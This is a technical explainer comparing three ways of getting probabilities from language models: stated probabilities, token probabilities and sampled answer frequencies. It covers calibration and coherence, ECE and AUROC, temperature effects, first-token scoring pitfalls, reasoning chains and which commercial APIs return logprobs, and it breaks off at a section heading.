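# Agreement between stated, token-level and sampled probabilities in language models

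## Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People use these models to answer factual questions, forecast events and stand in for survey respondents, and in all of these uses it helps to know how much probability the model assigns to an answer. There are three ways to find out. The first is to ask the model for a number, such as "90%". The second is to read the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. Each way of getting a probability from the model is a channel.

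The channels often give different numbers for the same question. For example, a model can state that a coin is fair but answer "heads" nearly every time someone asks it to flip one. Whether that is a fault depends on what the prompt asked for. Comparisons between channels can easily mislead when the numbers are probabilities of different things.

### From a prompt to a text

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

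To turn this distribution into text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. It usually picks by sampling, which *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes as a lottery weighted by the token probabilities. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the lottery may return "David", and the next draw will then probably return "Fincher". Each draw is random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. The alternative is greedy decoding, where the software takes the most probable token at every step and gets the same text every time.

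Temperature is a setting that rescales the scores before the softmax. At temperature 1, sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it, without changing the ranking of tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1. It rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at temperature 10, barely ahead of the other three words. The proportion of sampled answers that agree therefore depends on the temperature used.

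In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The result is a base model, whose probabilities approximate how often each continuation follows in text of that kind. Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three methods: training on example responses, training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

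Post-training also changes what the token probabilities are trained to match. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that pretraining fits a whole distribution, while reward-based training scores one response at a time. Reward is then highest when the model puts all the probability on the single best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution, so the model may still give some probability to other responses.

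### One question, three numbers

Suppose someone asks a post-trained model for the capital of Australia. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The stated probability is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right. If the model writes "Canberra, 0.95", the stated probability is 0.95. This number is itself sampled text, so another run could produce 0.9. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) called this "verbalized probability", and much of the later literature calls it "verbalized confidence".

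The token probability of an answer comes from the model's distribution over the next token when the prompt is only the question. If that distribution gives "Canberra" 0.62, "The" 0.22, "Sydney" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.01, the token probability of "Canberra" is 0.62. The text before the answer is called the scoring context, and changing it can change the answer's probability. Answers with several tokens need a rule for combining the token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length.

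The answer frequency comes from sending the bare question 100 times at temperature 1. The model answers Canberra 81 times and Sydney 19 times, so the frequency of Canberra is 0.81. This is higher than 0.62 because most of the replies that begin with "The" continue as "The capital is Canberra", which counts as the same answer. The probability of a single string leaves out these other wordings. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives a formula that includes them, in which the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that state it.

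The three methods give 0.95, 0.62 and 0.81 for the same model and question, but these numbers are not all probabilities of the same thing. That problem comes before the question of whether any of them is the model's credence, its degree of belief that Canberra is the capital.

### What the probability is a probability of

The 0.62 and the 0.81 are probabilities about what the model will write, while the 0.95 is about whether the answer is right. The two kinds of probability can differ widely even in a model that makes no mistakes.

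One of the arithmetic tasks that Lin and colleagues built for testing calibration asks for any prime number below 208. A model that picks evenly among the 46 correct answers, and never names anything else, gives the answer 101 with probability 1/46, or about 0.02, but the probability that 101 is correct is 1. The token probability is low only because the question has many correct answers. Lin and colleagues point out that wording can have the same effect. A claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them, so low token probabilities can reflect uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, without any uncertainty about whether it is true.

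The prompt determines what a token probability refers to, so a different prompt can still make it bear on correctness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a format called P(True), in which the prompt shows a question and a proposed answer (the first president of the United States, George Washington) and offers two options, true and false. The experimenter then reads the probability of the option "True". This is a token probability like the 0.62 above, but it is the probability that the answer is correct rather than the probability that the model gives that answer.

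An event has a probability whether or not anybody answers a question about it, and this can differ from the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, a prediction of rain is correct with probability 0.7, and a prediction of a dry day is correct with probability 0.3. How often the model predicts rain over repeated samples is another number, and a sensible model may well predict rain every time. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that always predicts heads is right 70% of the time, but a model that predicts heads in 70% of its samples is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Wagner and Abend conclude that when a prompt asks for a prediction and accuracy is the aim, the model should put all its probability on the most likely outcome, so its output distribution should not be expected to match the event's.

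Letting a base model complete a sentence about the event avoids asking for a prediction, but the resulting probabilities can still be misleading. A base model approximates how people write, and people leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Suppose a model always answers "heads" when asked about a fair coin, but states that the probability of heads is 0.5. These conflict only if the model was supposed to draw at random. If the prompt is "Flip a fair coin and report the result", the answers over many runs should split about evenly, so always answering heads contradicts the stated probability. If the prompt is "A fair coin has landed. Guess which side is up", any mixture of heads and tails will be right half the time, so always guessing heads is consistent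 with stating 0.5.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) tested Llama-3 with the prompts "Flip a coin." and "Flip a fair coin." at temperatures from 0 to 1, and the model gave heads in all 660 flips. This is a failure because the model was asked for a random draw, but no single reply could reveal it, since heads is a valid outcome for one flip. People have a milder form of the same habit. When asked to make up a sequence of coin flips, they start with heads more than 80% of the time, but they go on to produce plenty of tails.

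### Calibration and coherence

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Lin and colleagues write the condition as Pr(the answer is correct | *p* = *p*₀) = *p*₀ for every *p*₀ between 0 and 1, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Calibration is a property of many answers, so it can't be judged from a single one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for comparisons with correctness, which is a useful rule. Two channels can agree with each other without being calibrated, since both may be wrong by the same amount.

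Probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the axioms of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and those of mutually exclusive answers cannot sum to more than 1. Two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a typical violation from earlier work, in which a model gives answer A with 100% confidence in one sample and answer B with 95% confidence in another sample from the same question. If A and B exclude each other, these confidences are incoherent because they sum to more than 1.

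Neither property implies the other. Suppose a model forecasts the weather for 20 days, ten in a dry month and ten in a wet one. When asked for the probability of rain, it states 0.5 every day. When asked for the probability that the day stays dry, it states 0.7 in the dry month and 0.3 in the wet month. It rains on three of the ten days in the dry month and seven of the ten in the wet month.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Came true |
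| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It will rain" (both months) | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| "It will stay dry" (dry month) | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| "It will stay dry" (wet month) | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |

Every row matches its outcomes exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these forecasts. But its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.2 on each day of the dry month and 0.8 on each day of the wet month, so it is incoherent on all 20 days. Conversely, a model that states 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every day is coherent but badly calibrated, because it rains on only half of the days.

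An experimenter can test coherence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, whereas testing calibration requires the right answers.

### Measures of calibration and agreement

Researchers use several measures to compare probabilities with outcomes or with each other. A channel can do well on one measure and badly on another, as an example with four invented answers shows.

| Answer | Stated probability | Token probability | Correct? |
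| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | yes |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 | no |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.25 | no |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of probabilities is from calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by their probability, finds the difference between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

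ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average probability in bin *b*|

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default; Lin and colleagues, for a closely related measure, put equal numbers of answers in each bin. With ten equal bins the stated probabilities in the table have an ECE of 0.46, mostly because answers 3 and 4 carry an average of 0.86 and are both wrong. The token probabilities have an ECE of 0.30. (Four answers are far too few for a real estimate.)

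AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the table, both channels score 1 because each places the two correct answers above the two wrong ones. Conversely, a model that states 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its stated probability is accurate on average but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

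Kim and Kang also caution that ECE treats a score as a probability of correctness, which a token probability need not be. For example, the prime-number model puts about 0.02 on each answer and is always right, so the ECE of its token probabilities is about 0.98, close to the worst possible value. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it needs some wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

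Correlation and the mean absolute gap compare two channels with each other, regardless of whether the answers are correct. Correlation measures how closely the two move together from one answer to the next. Pearson's version measures how closely the pairs lie to a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks; both run from −1 to 1. The mean absolute gap is the average size of the difference between the two numbers. In the table, the correlation is exactly 1 because each step of 0.04 in the stated probability goes with a step of 0.20 in the token probability, but the mean absolute gap is large, at 0.35. The gap can also be small when the correlation is low. Zhang and colleagues note that two channels that both bunch in a narrow range will be close together even if neither carries much information about individual answers.

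Total variation distance compares whole distributions, which makes it the natural measure when a model has to draw from a distribution with known probabilities. For distributions *p* and *q* over the same outcomes,

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

with the sum running over every outcome *x*. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Arabi and colleagues give the plain meaning: take any group of outcomes, compare how probable it is under *p* and under *q*, and the distance is the widest disagreement that any choice of group can produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random coin flip 200 times and got heads in 85% of the calls. Against a fair coin that is a distance of ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35. On their fair-coin task Claude Sonnet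 4.5 had a distance of 0.500, meaning that it gave the same side every time, and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.055.

For a fair coin, 0.5 is also the largest possible distance if the model answers only heads or tails, since even a model that always gives the same answer gets half of the distribution right. The maximum is higher for a biased coin. Arabi and colleagues specified a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct put 0.678 on heads. If the rest of its probability counts as tails, the distance is 0.673, out of a possible 0.995.

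## Measuring token probabilities and answer frequencies

Token probabilities and answer frequencies are two measurements of the same distribution. Token probabilities show directly how likely the model is to produce an answer, while counting answers over many samples estimates that likelihood. Under the right conditions the two must agree, so a gap between them usually comes from the way they were measured.

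### When the two must agree

A complete response *r* to a prompt *x* has a probability P(*r* | *x*), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Some of the possible responses state the answer *a*. At temperature 1, the probability that a single sample states *a* is the sum over all of them:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*), over every response *r* that states *a*

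Each of *n* samples gives the answer *a* with probability P(*a* | *x*), so the expected count of *a* is *n* × P(*a* | *x*) and its expected frequency is P(*a* | *x*). This holds for any model, however badly calibrated.

In the Canberra example, the 0.62 was only part of the sum, and the 0.81 was an estimate of the whole.

Because of this identity, one reading of the token probabilities can replace hundreds of queries. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using the probabilities to approximate the frequencies that many identical queries would give, but warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

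The prompt must be identical in both measurements, including any system prompt and the template that marks the turns of a conversation.

### Temperature and cut-offs

The softmax makes each probability proportional to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the token's score. A temperature *T* replaces *z* with *z*/*T*, which amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling:

*p*_T(*i*) = *p*_i^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*_j^(1/*T*)

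Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "No" has 0.30. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares both, and "Yes" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. At a temperature of 2 it takes square roots, and "Yes" falls to 0.604.

Software applies the temperature to one token at a time, so the effect is harder to predict when an answer has several wordings. Suppose a right answer has a total probability of 0.60, split among three wordings that start with different tokens and have a probability of 0.20 each. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and always starts with the same token. Suppose also that the first token of each wording fully determines the rest. The table gives the expected frequencies in both cases.

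| Temperature | "Yes" (0.70 in one token) | Right answer (0.60 in three wordings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.770 | 0.527 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.429 |
| 0.4 | 0.893 | 0.347 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature favours the most probable token, which may not belong to the most probable answer. In the last column, the right answer is the most common one at temperature 1 but never appears under greedy decoding.

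Researchers often sample at temperatures below 1. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) drew 40 samples per question at 0.4, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7. The resulting frequencies can help indicate whether an answer is right, but they don't estimate the model's own probabilities. If a model chooses between two single-token answers and gives one a probability of 0.70, that answer would appear in about 89% of samples at temperature 0.4 and 77% at 0.7.

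A setting called top-p has a similar effect. It keeps the fewest most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least *p* and discards the rest. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, a model that reproduces the odds perfectly, with one token for each side, gives "tails" a probability of 0.995. With top-p at 0.99, "tails" alone passes the threshold, so the model never answers "heads".

### The first token and the written answer

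The way to get a token probability with the least computation is to read only the first token of the reply. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This was standard practice when Wang, Ma and colleagues tested it in *My Answer is C* (2024) by comparing these answers with the ones six instruction-tuned models wrote. They used greedy decoding, so sampling noise did not affect the result.

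On survey questions about public issues, the first-token choice and the written answer of Llama2-7b-Chat differed 66.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the differences came from refusals, where the model declined to give an opinion in writing but one option letter still had the highest first-token probability. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the 7b model's two answers differed 51.4% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 41.0% from the text but 34.9% from the first token. The Mistral models had lower mismatch rates, between 9.0% and 15.1%.

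Asking for a particular format helped less than one might expect. One prompt included a sample question with the line "Answer: C" to show the layout. With this prompt, Llama2-70b-Chat ranked "C" highest at the first token about 85% of the time, against 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the prompt changed. The exception was Mistral, where the two kinds of answer matched and were about equally robust.

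Newer models have the same problem. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a short note about a passage, then a multiple-choice question on that passage. They asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, and allowed the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and models often followed that first. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of about 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². Standard scoring rescales those five probabilities to add up to 1, so the result looks like an ordinary forecast. When the model could write freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on the next line.

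Option mass is the total probability on the permitted options before any rescaling. Its median was below 0.5 for all nine models that Guo and colleagues scored with this prompt. When they prefilled the start of the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above 0.5 for all nine. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUROC of the forecasts rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.62. Even with prefilling, their Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

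Prefilling doesn't always work, either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that prefilling made the top token a valid option more often in every model tested, but the rate on MMLU was 99.3% for one model and only 41.2% for another. Prefilling also changes the scoring context, so the answer frequencies used for comparison must come from samples that start with the same words.

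A small option mass suggests that the rescaled score may be unreliable, but the score can still be informative. Guo and colleagues tested the lm-polygraph software package's implementation of P(True), which uses only the probability of "True". On three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" had almost no probability because the prompt had labelled them (A) and (B), and the models were about to write a label or the letter of an answer. The raw probability of "True" distinguished right from wrong answers to trivia questions no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.86. Rescaling did not improve the forecasts of reader accuracy, so one can only tell whether a rescaled score is informative by testing it against outcomes.

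*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failing to answer from answering incorrectly. It subtracts the highest score among all other tokens from the highest score among the permitted answers. The result is negative when the model was not about to give a permitted answer, and positive when it was about to give one, even if that answer is wrong.

In a free-form reply, the first token may have nothing to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the experimenters forced the model to start with one of its less probable tokens, it solved the problems almost as often. The 0.995 reflects the model's usual way of starting a reply and shouldn't be read as confidence in the solution.

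### Summing over answer tokens

A better method is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that state the same answer and record how much probability is left over. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) did this for yes-or-no questions with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Among the 100 most probable next tokens, it added up the probabilities of those that matched "yes" and those that matched "no", ignoring spaces and capitalization, then divided each sum by the total of the two. The median total was 0.968. Totals were lower for questions that offered two labels and asked whether either applied, with 29.8% of them below 0.8.

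The expected frequency of "yes" is less certain when the variants of "yes" and "no" have a low total probability. Suppose the variants of "yes" add up to 0.50 and those of "no" to 0.25. The rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67. But the remaining 0.25 belongs to replies that start some other way and may end up as yes, no or neither. At temperature 1, the expected frequency of "yes" could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. If the total were 0.97 instead of 0.75, this range would be only 0.03 wide.

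Commercial interfaces return only a few of the top tokens, which can hide part of the distribution. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, used the top 20 from GPT-4o and found that they consistently included the option letters. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used the top five and excluded every condition in which the valid answers among them had a total probability below 0.90. Its answers were numbers, which some models write digit by digit. The probability of "23" is then the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". The probability of the answer 2 must include the probability that the reply ends after that digit, since otherwise it would also count 20, 23 and every other number that starts with 2. An interface normally reports the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit that the model wrote, so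 numbers that start with a different digit need further samples or a prefilled first digit.

Two tokenisation mistakes are easy to make. Some prompt templates leave out the final space, so the most probable next token is a space and the options appear to have almost no probability. Guo and colleagues found this with Mistral and Falcon models. In other cases, all the options start with the same token, so its probability can't distinguish between them. Printing the most probable tokens and a few ordinary replies before scoring would catch most of these errors.

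### Long answers, many wordings and lettered options

For an answer of several tokens, the experimenter can supply the text and read each token's probability without sampling. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers this way, normalizing over the whole vocabulary and applying no temperature or top-p. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of that exact text.

Lyu and colleagues, like Kim and Kang, correct for length with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which they compute as the exponential of the average log-probability. The result is not a probability. If one answer is a single token with probability 0.6 and the only alternative is four tokens long with probability 0.4, the geometric means are 0.6 and 0.4^(1/4) = 0.795. These add up to almost 1.4, and the less probable answer gets the higher score. Length-normalised scores may still help to rank answers to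 different questions, but they should not be compared with answer frequencies.

The usefulness of these scores also seems to depend on which tokens they cover. Lyu and colleagues averaged over the whole output, which for most of their prompts included the reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this average had a Brier score of 0.252, worse than the 0.154 for the frequency of the most common answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues used the unnormalised probability of the output sequence, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across each dataset. On trivia questions with short answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.84, better than the 0.79 for agreement between samples. The two results do not really conflict, because they use different measures and models.

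Guo and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues with describing "surface form competition", in which different wordings compete for probability, in 2021. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) looked for its effects by adding up the first-token probabilities of all accepted forms of the right answer. In 128 cases, Qwen3.5-9B Instruct gave these forms a total probability of at least 0.2 but began its answer with a token that belonged to none of them. Competition between wordings can't be the whole explanation, because in instruction-tuned models the wrong token's probability in such cases rose with model size. A wrong token with more than half the probability is more likely than all wordings of the right answer combined.

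The first few tokens of an answer can also be ambiguous. A reply that opens with "George Washington" may refer to the first president or to George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist. Adding up the probabilities of openings would count both as the president.

Lettered options avoid these problems because each answer has one short label. However, models give higher probability to some labels regardless of what they stand for. Guo and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" for both orderings of the same list. The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average each answer's probability. If "Yes" gets 0.80 as option A and 0.50 as option B, the average is 0.65. Each order is a separate prompt, so answer frequencies must be sampled with the same mix of orders to be comparable with this average.

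Wang and colleagues asked every survey question in ten orders and used entropy to measure how much the chosen answer varied. Entropy is 0 when the choice never changes and grows as the choices spread out. With their least restrictive prompt, Llama2-7b-Chat scored 1.19 for first-token choices and 0.41 for written answers. Some of that difference may come from refusals, since a model that declines a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

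### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the token probability at the end of a chain depends on what the chain concluded. If *c* is a chain, the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains that the model might write:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *c*)

Suppose an experimenter samples ten chains of thought for a yes-or-no question. Seven end with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and three with 0.02. Each chain ends nearly certain of its answer, but the average probability of "Yes" is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.02) / 10 ≈ 0.70. The uncertainty is about which answer the reasoning will reach, so the final probability from a single chain does not show it.

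This fits what *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* found in mathematical reasoning. Individual token probabilities were often close to 1 and poorly calibrated, while patterns of token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning more reliably predicted whether the answer was right.

There are too many possible chains to list, so the practical method is to sample complete responses and count the answers. Averaging the end-of-chain probabilities estimates the same quantity, but in the example it reduces the variance by only about 6%, because most of the variation comes from differences between chains.

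Reasoning also changes the model's distribution over answers. A first-token probability measured with reasoning off and an answer frequency collected with reasoning on come from different conditions, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Lyu and colleagues found that prompting for an explanation before the answer improved the Brier scores of sample-based confidence in all the larger models they tested.

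### Counting samples by meaning

Researchers must sort free-form samples by answer before counting them, and simple rules do this badly. Wang and colleagues compared methods for mapping written replies to survey options. String matching was right 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a small language model they had trained for the task.

For open questions there is no fixed list of options, so researchers group the samples by meaning. Semantic entropy is a measure built on such groups. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used a model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another, to put equivalent responses together. The probability of a group *g* is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in it, and the entropy is

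*H* = −Σ P(*g*) log P(*g*)

In the Canberra example, treating "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney" as three separate answers with probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 gives an entropy of 0.93. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19 and lowers the entropy to 0.49. The higher figure includes uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about the capital. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that averages −log P(*g*) over the groups, giving rare answers the same weight as common ones.

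Adding up response probabilities misses any wording that did not appear in the samples, which could be most of the possible wordings when there are only five samples. Counting the samples in each group avoids this bias at temperature 1 and does not require access to token probabilities, but it is noisier.

Hobelsberger and colleagues average the similarity between all pairs of samples instead of grouping them. This average is on a different scale from an answer frequency. If 70% of samples give one answer and 30% another, and similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is about 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the frequency of the more common answer is 0.7.

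### How many samples are enough

The standard error of an answer frequency is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the answer's true probability and *n* is the number of samples. For *p* = 0.7, it is about 0.10 with 20 samples and 0.03 with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Suppose the token probability of "Yes" is 0.70, but only 60% of samples answer yes. With 20 samples, the gap is about one standard error, which is no evidence of a mismatch. With 200 samples, it is about three standard errors, and the temperature and prompt are worth checking.

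Rare answers are particularly hard to measure by sampling. If a model picks evenly among the 46 primes below 208, about a third of sets of 50 samples will not include 101. The measured frequency of 101 will then be zero, although its probability is about 2%.

In small samples, the frequency of the most common answer also tends to overestimate its probability. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 and the experimenter draws five samples, the more common answer appears at least three times, and its share averages 0.69. Lyu and colleagues still saw notable improvements in calibration with only three to five samples. They measured calibration over whole datasets, where errors on individual questions partly cancel out, so their result doesn't justify using five samples to estimate the probability of a single answer.

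Token probabilities have no sampling error, but they can vary slightly between runs. When Li and colleagues repeated their readings on 20 items, 75.8% were identical to two decimals and the average difference was 0.005.

### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full probability distribution over the next token. Li and colleagues did so for Qwen3.8-27B on two graphics cards. Users of commercial models depend on the provider's interface, which may return token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs.

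OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for logprobs, temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons before answering. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so token probabilities are unavailable for both. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", and OpenAI lists the same option for GPT-6.1 Terra. Logprobs can be missing even without reasoning. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that these two earlier models returned an empty list of logprobs when the request also required a fixed output format.

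Google added logprobs for Gemini to its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later models don't support them. A developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply in the thread confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return logprobs and that this was intended.

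Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs among the settings that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. Most of these settings produce no error, so a developer could easily miss this. Anthropic keeps reasoning permanently on for Claude Fable 5.2 and rejects prefilled replies, so an experimenter can't start the answer for the model. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the previous version accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99, or no setting at all. That temperature is at least the one at which answer frequencies estimate the model's own probabilities.

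Of the two methods, only counting samples works for models that always reason and return no logprobs. Each sample needs its own chain of reasoning, so a test with 1,000 questions and 200 samples per question takes 200,000 chains.

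## Asking a model to state a probability

Like counting samples, asking for a probability works with any model that writes text, including commercial models that return no token probabilities. It takes much less computation than sampling because one reply can contain both the answer and the probability. But the stated probability is generated text, so it depends on the wording of the request, which numbers the model tends to write, and whose answer the model appears to be rating.

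Lin and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, though they credit the writer Gwern Branwen with an earlier demonstration on trivia questions. They collected GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 arithmetic questions and labelled each answer with the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They then trained GPT-3 to state these percentages. On new questions with several correct answers, the trained model's stated probabilities had a better Brier score than the token probabilities of its answers, at 0.220 against 0.374. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, at 0.104 against 0.155. Current models will state a probability on request, without special training or examples.

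### Ways of asking

Most requests for a probability take one of five forms. The replies in the table are invented.

| Request | Possible reply |
| --- | --- |
| An answer and a number | "Canberra, 95%" |
| A number for a supplied answer | "95%" (the prompt already contains "Canberra") |
| Several candidates with probabilities | "Canberra 90%, Sydney 15%" |
| A full distribution | "Canberra 90%, Sydney 8%, anything else 2%" |
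| A number after reasoning | A paragraph comparing Canberra with Sydney, then "Canberra, 95%" |

When a model gives an answer and a probability together, it may give a different answer on the next call, and the two probabilities would then apply to different answers. Supplying the answer in the prompt prevents this and lets the experimenter ask about claims that the model would not have produced itself. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, supplied claims with no settled truth value and asked for a number between 0% and 100%. Their prompt also invited the model to be cautious and give moderate probabilities when unsure. Such an instruction may itself push the numbers towards the middle.

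The scale can use words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows each model its own earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of 0.1.

Asking for several candidates makes the model write down at least one alternative. One prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tells the model to reason step by step and then give its two best guesses, each with a probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which the probabilities of such candidates often added up to more than 1, as in the third row of the table. A request for a full distribution tells the model to make the probabilities add up to 1. In results Jhang cites, this format improved the Brier score and ECE on several datasets with closed sets of answers, especially for smaller models, but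 made both worse for Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

If all these formats measured the same thing, a model's answers would rank in roughly the same order of confidence in each. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using five small Qwen2.5 models and factual and mathematical questions. They asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

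The Spearman correlation was 0.126 between the numbers and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choices, and −0.069 between the numbers and the choices. The two correlations involving the numbers were low partly because the numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. The scoring rule makes answering worthwhile whenever the probability of being right is above 2/3, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent, but a result from one format may not hold in another.

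### The stated number is a sample

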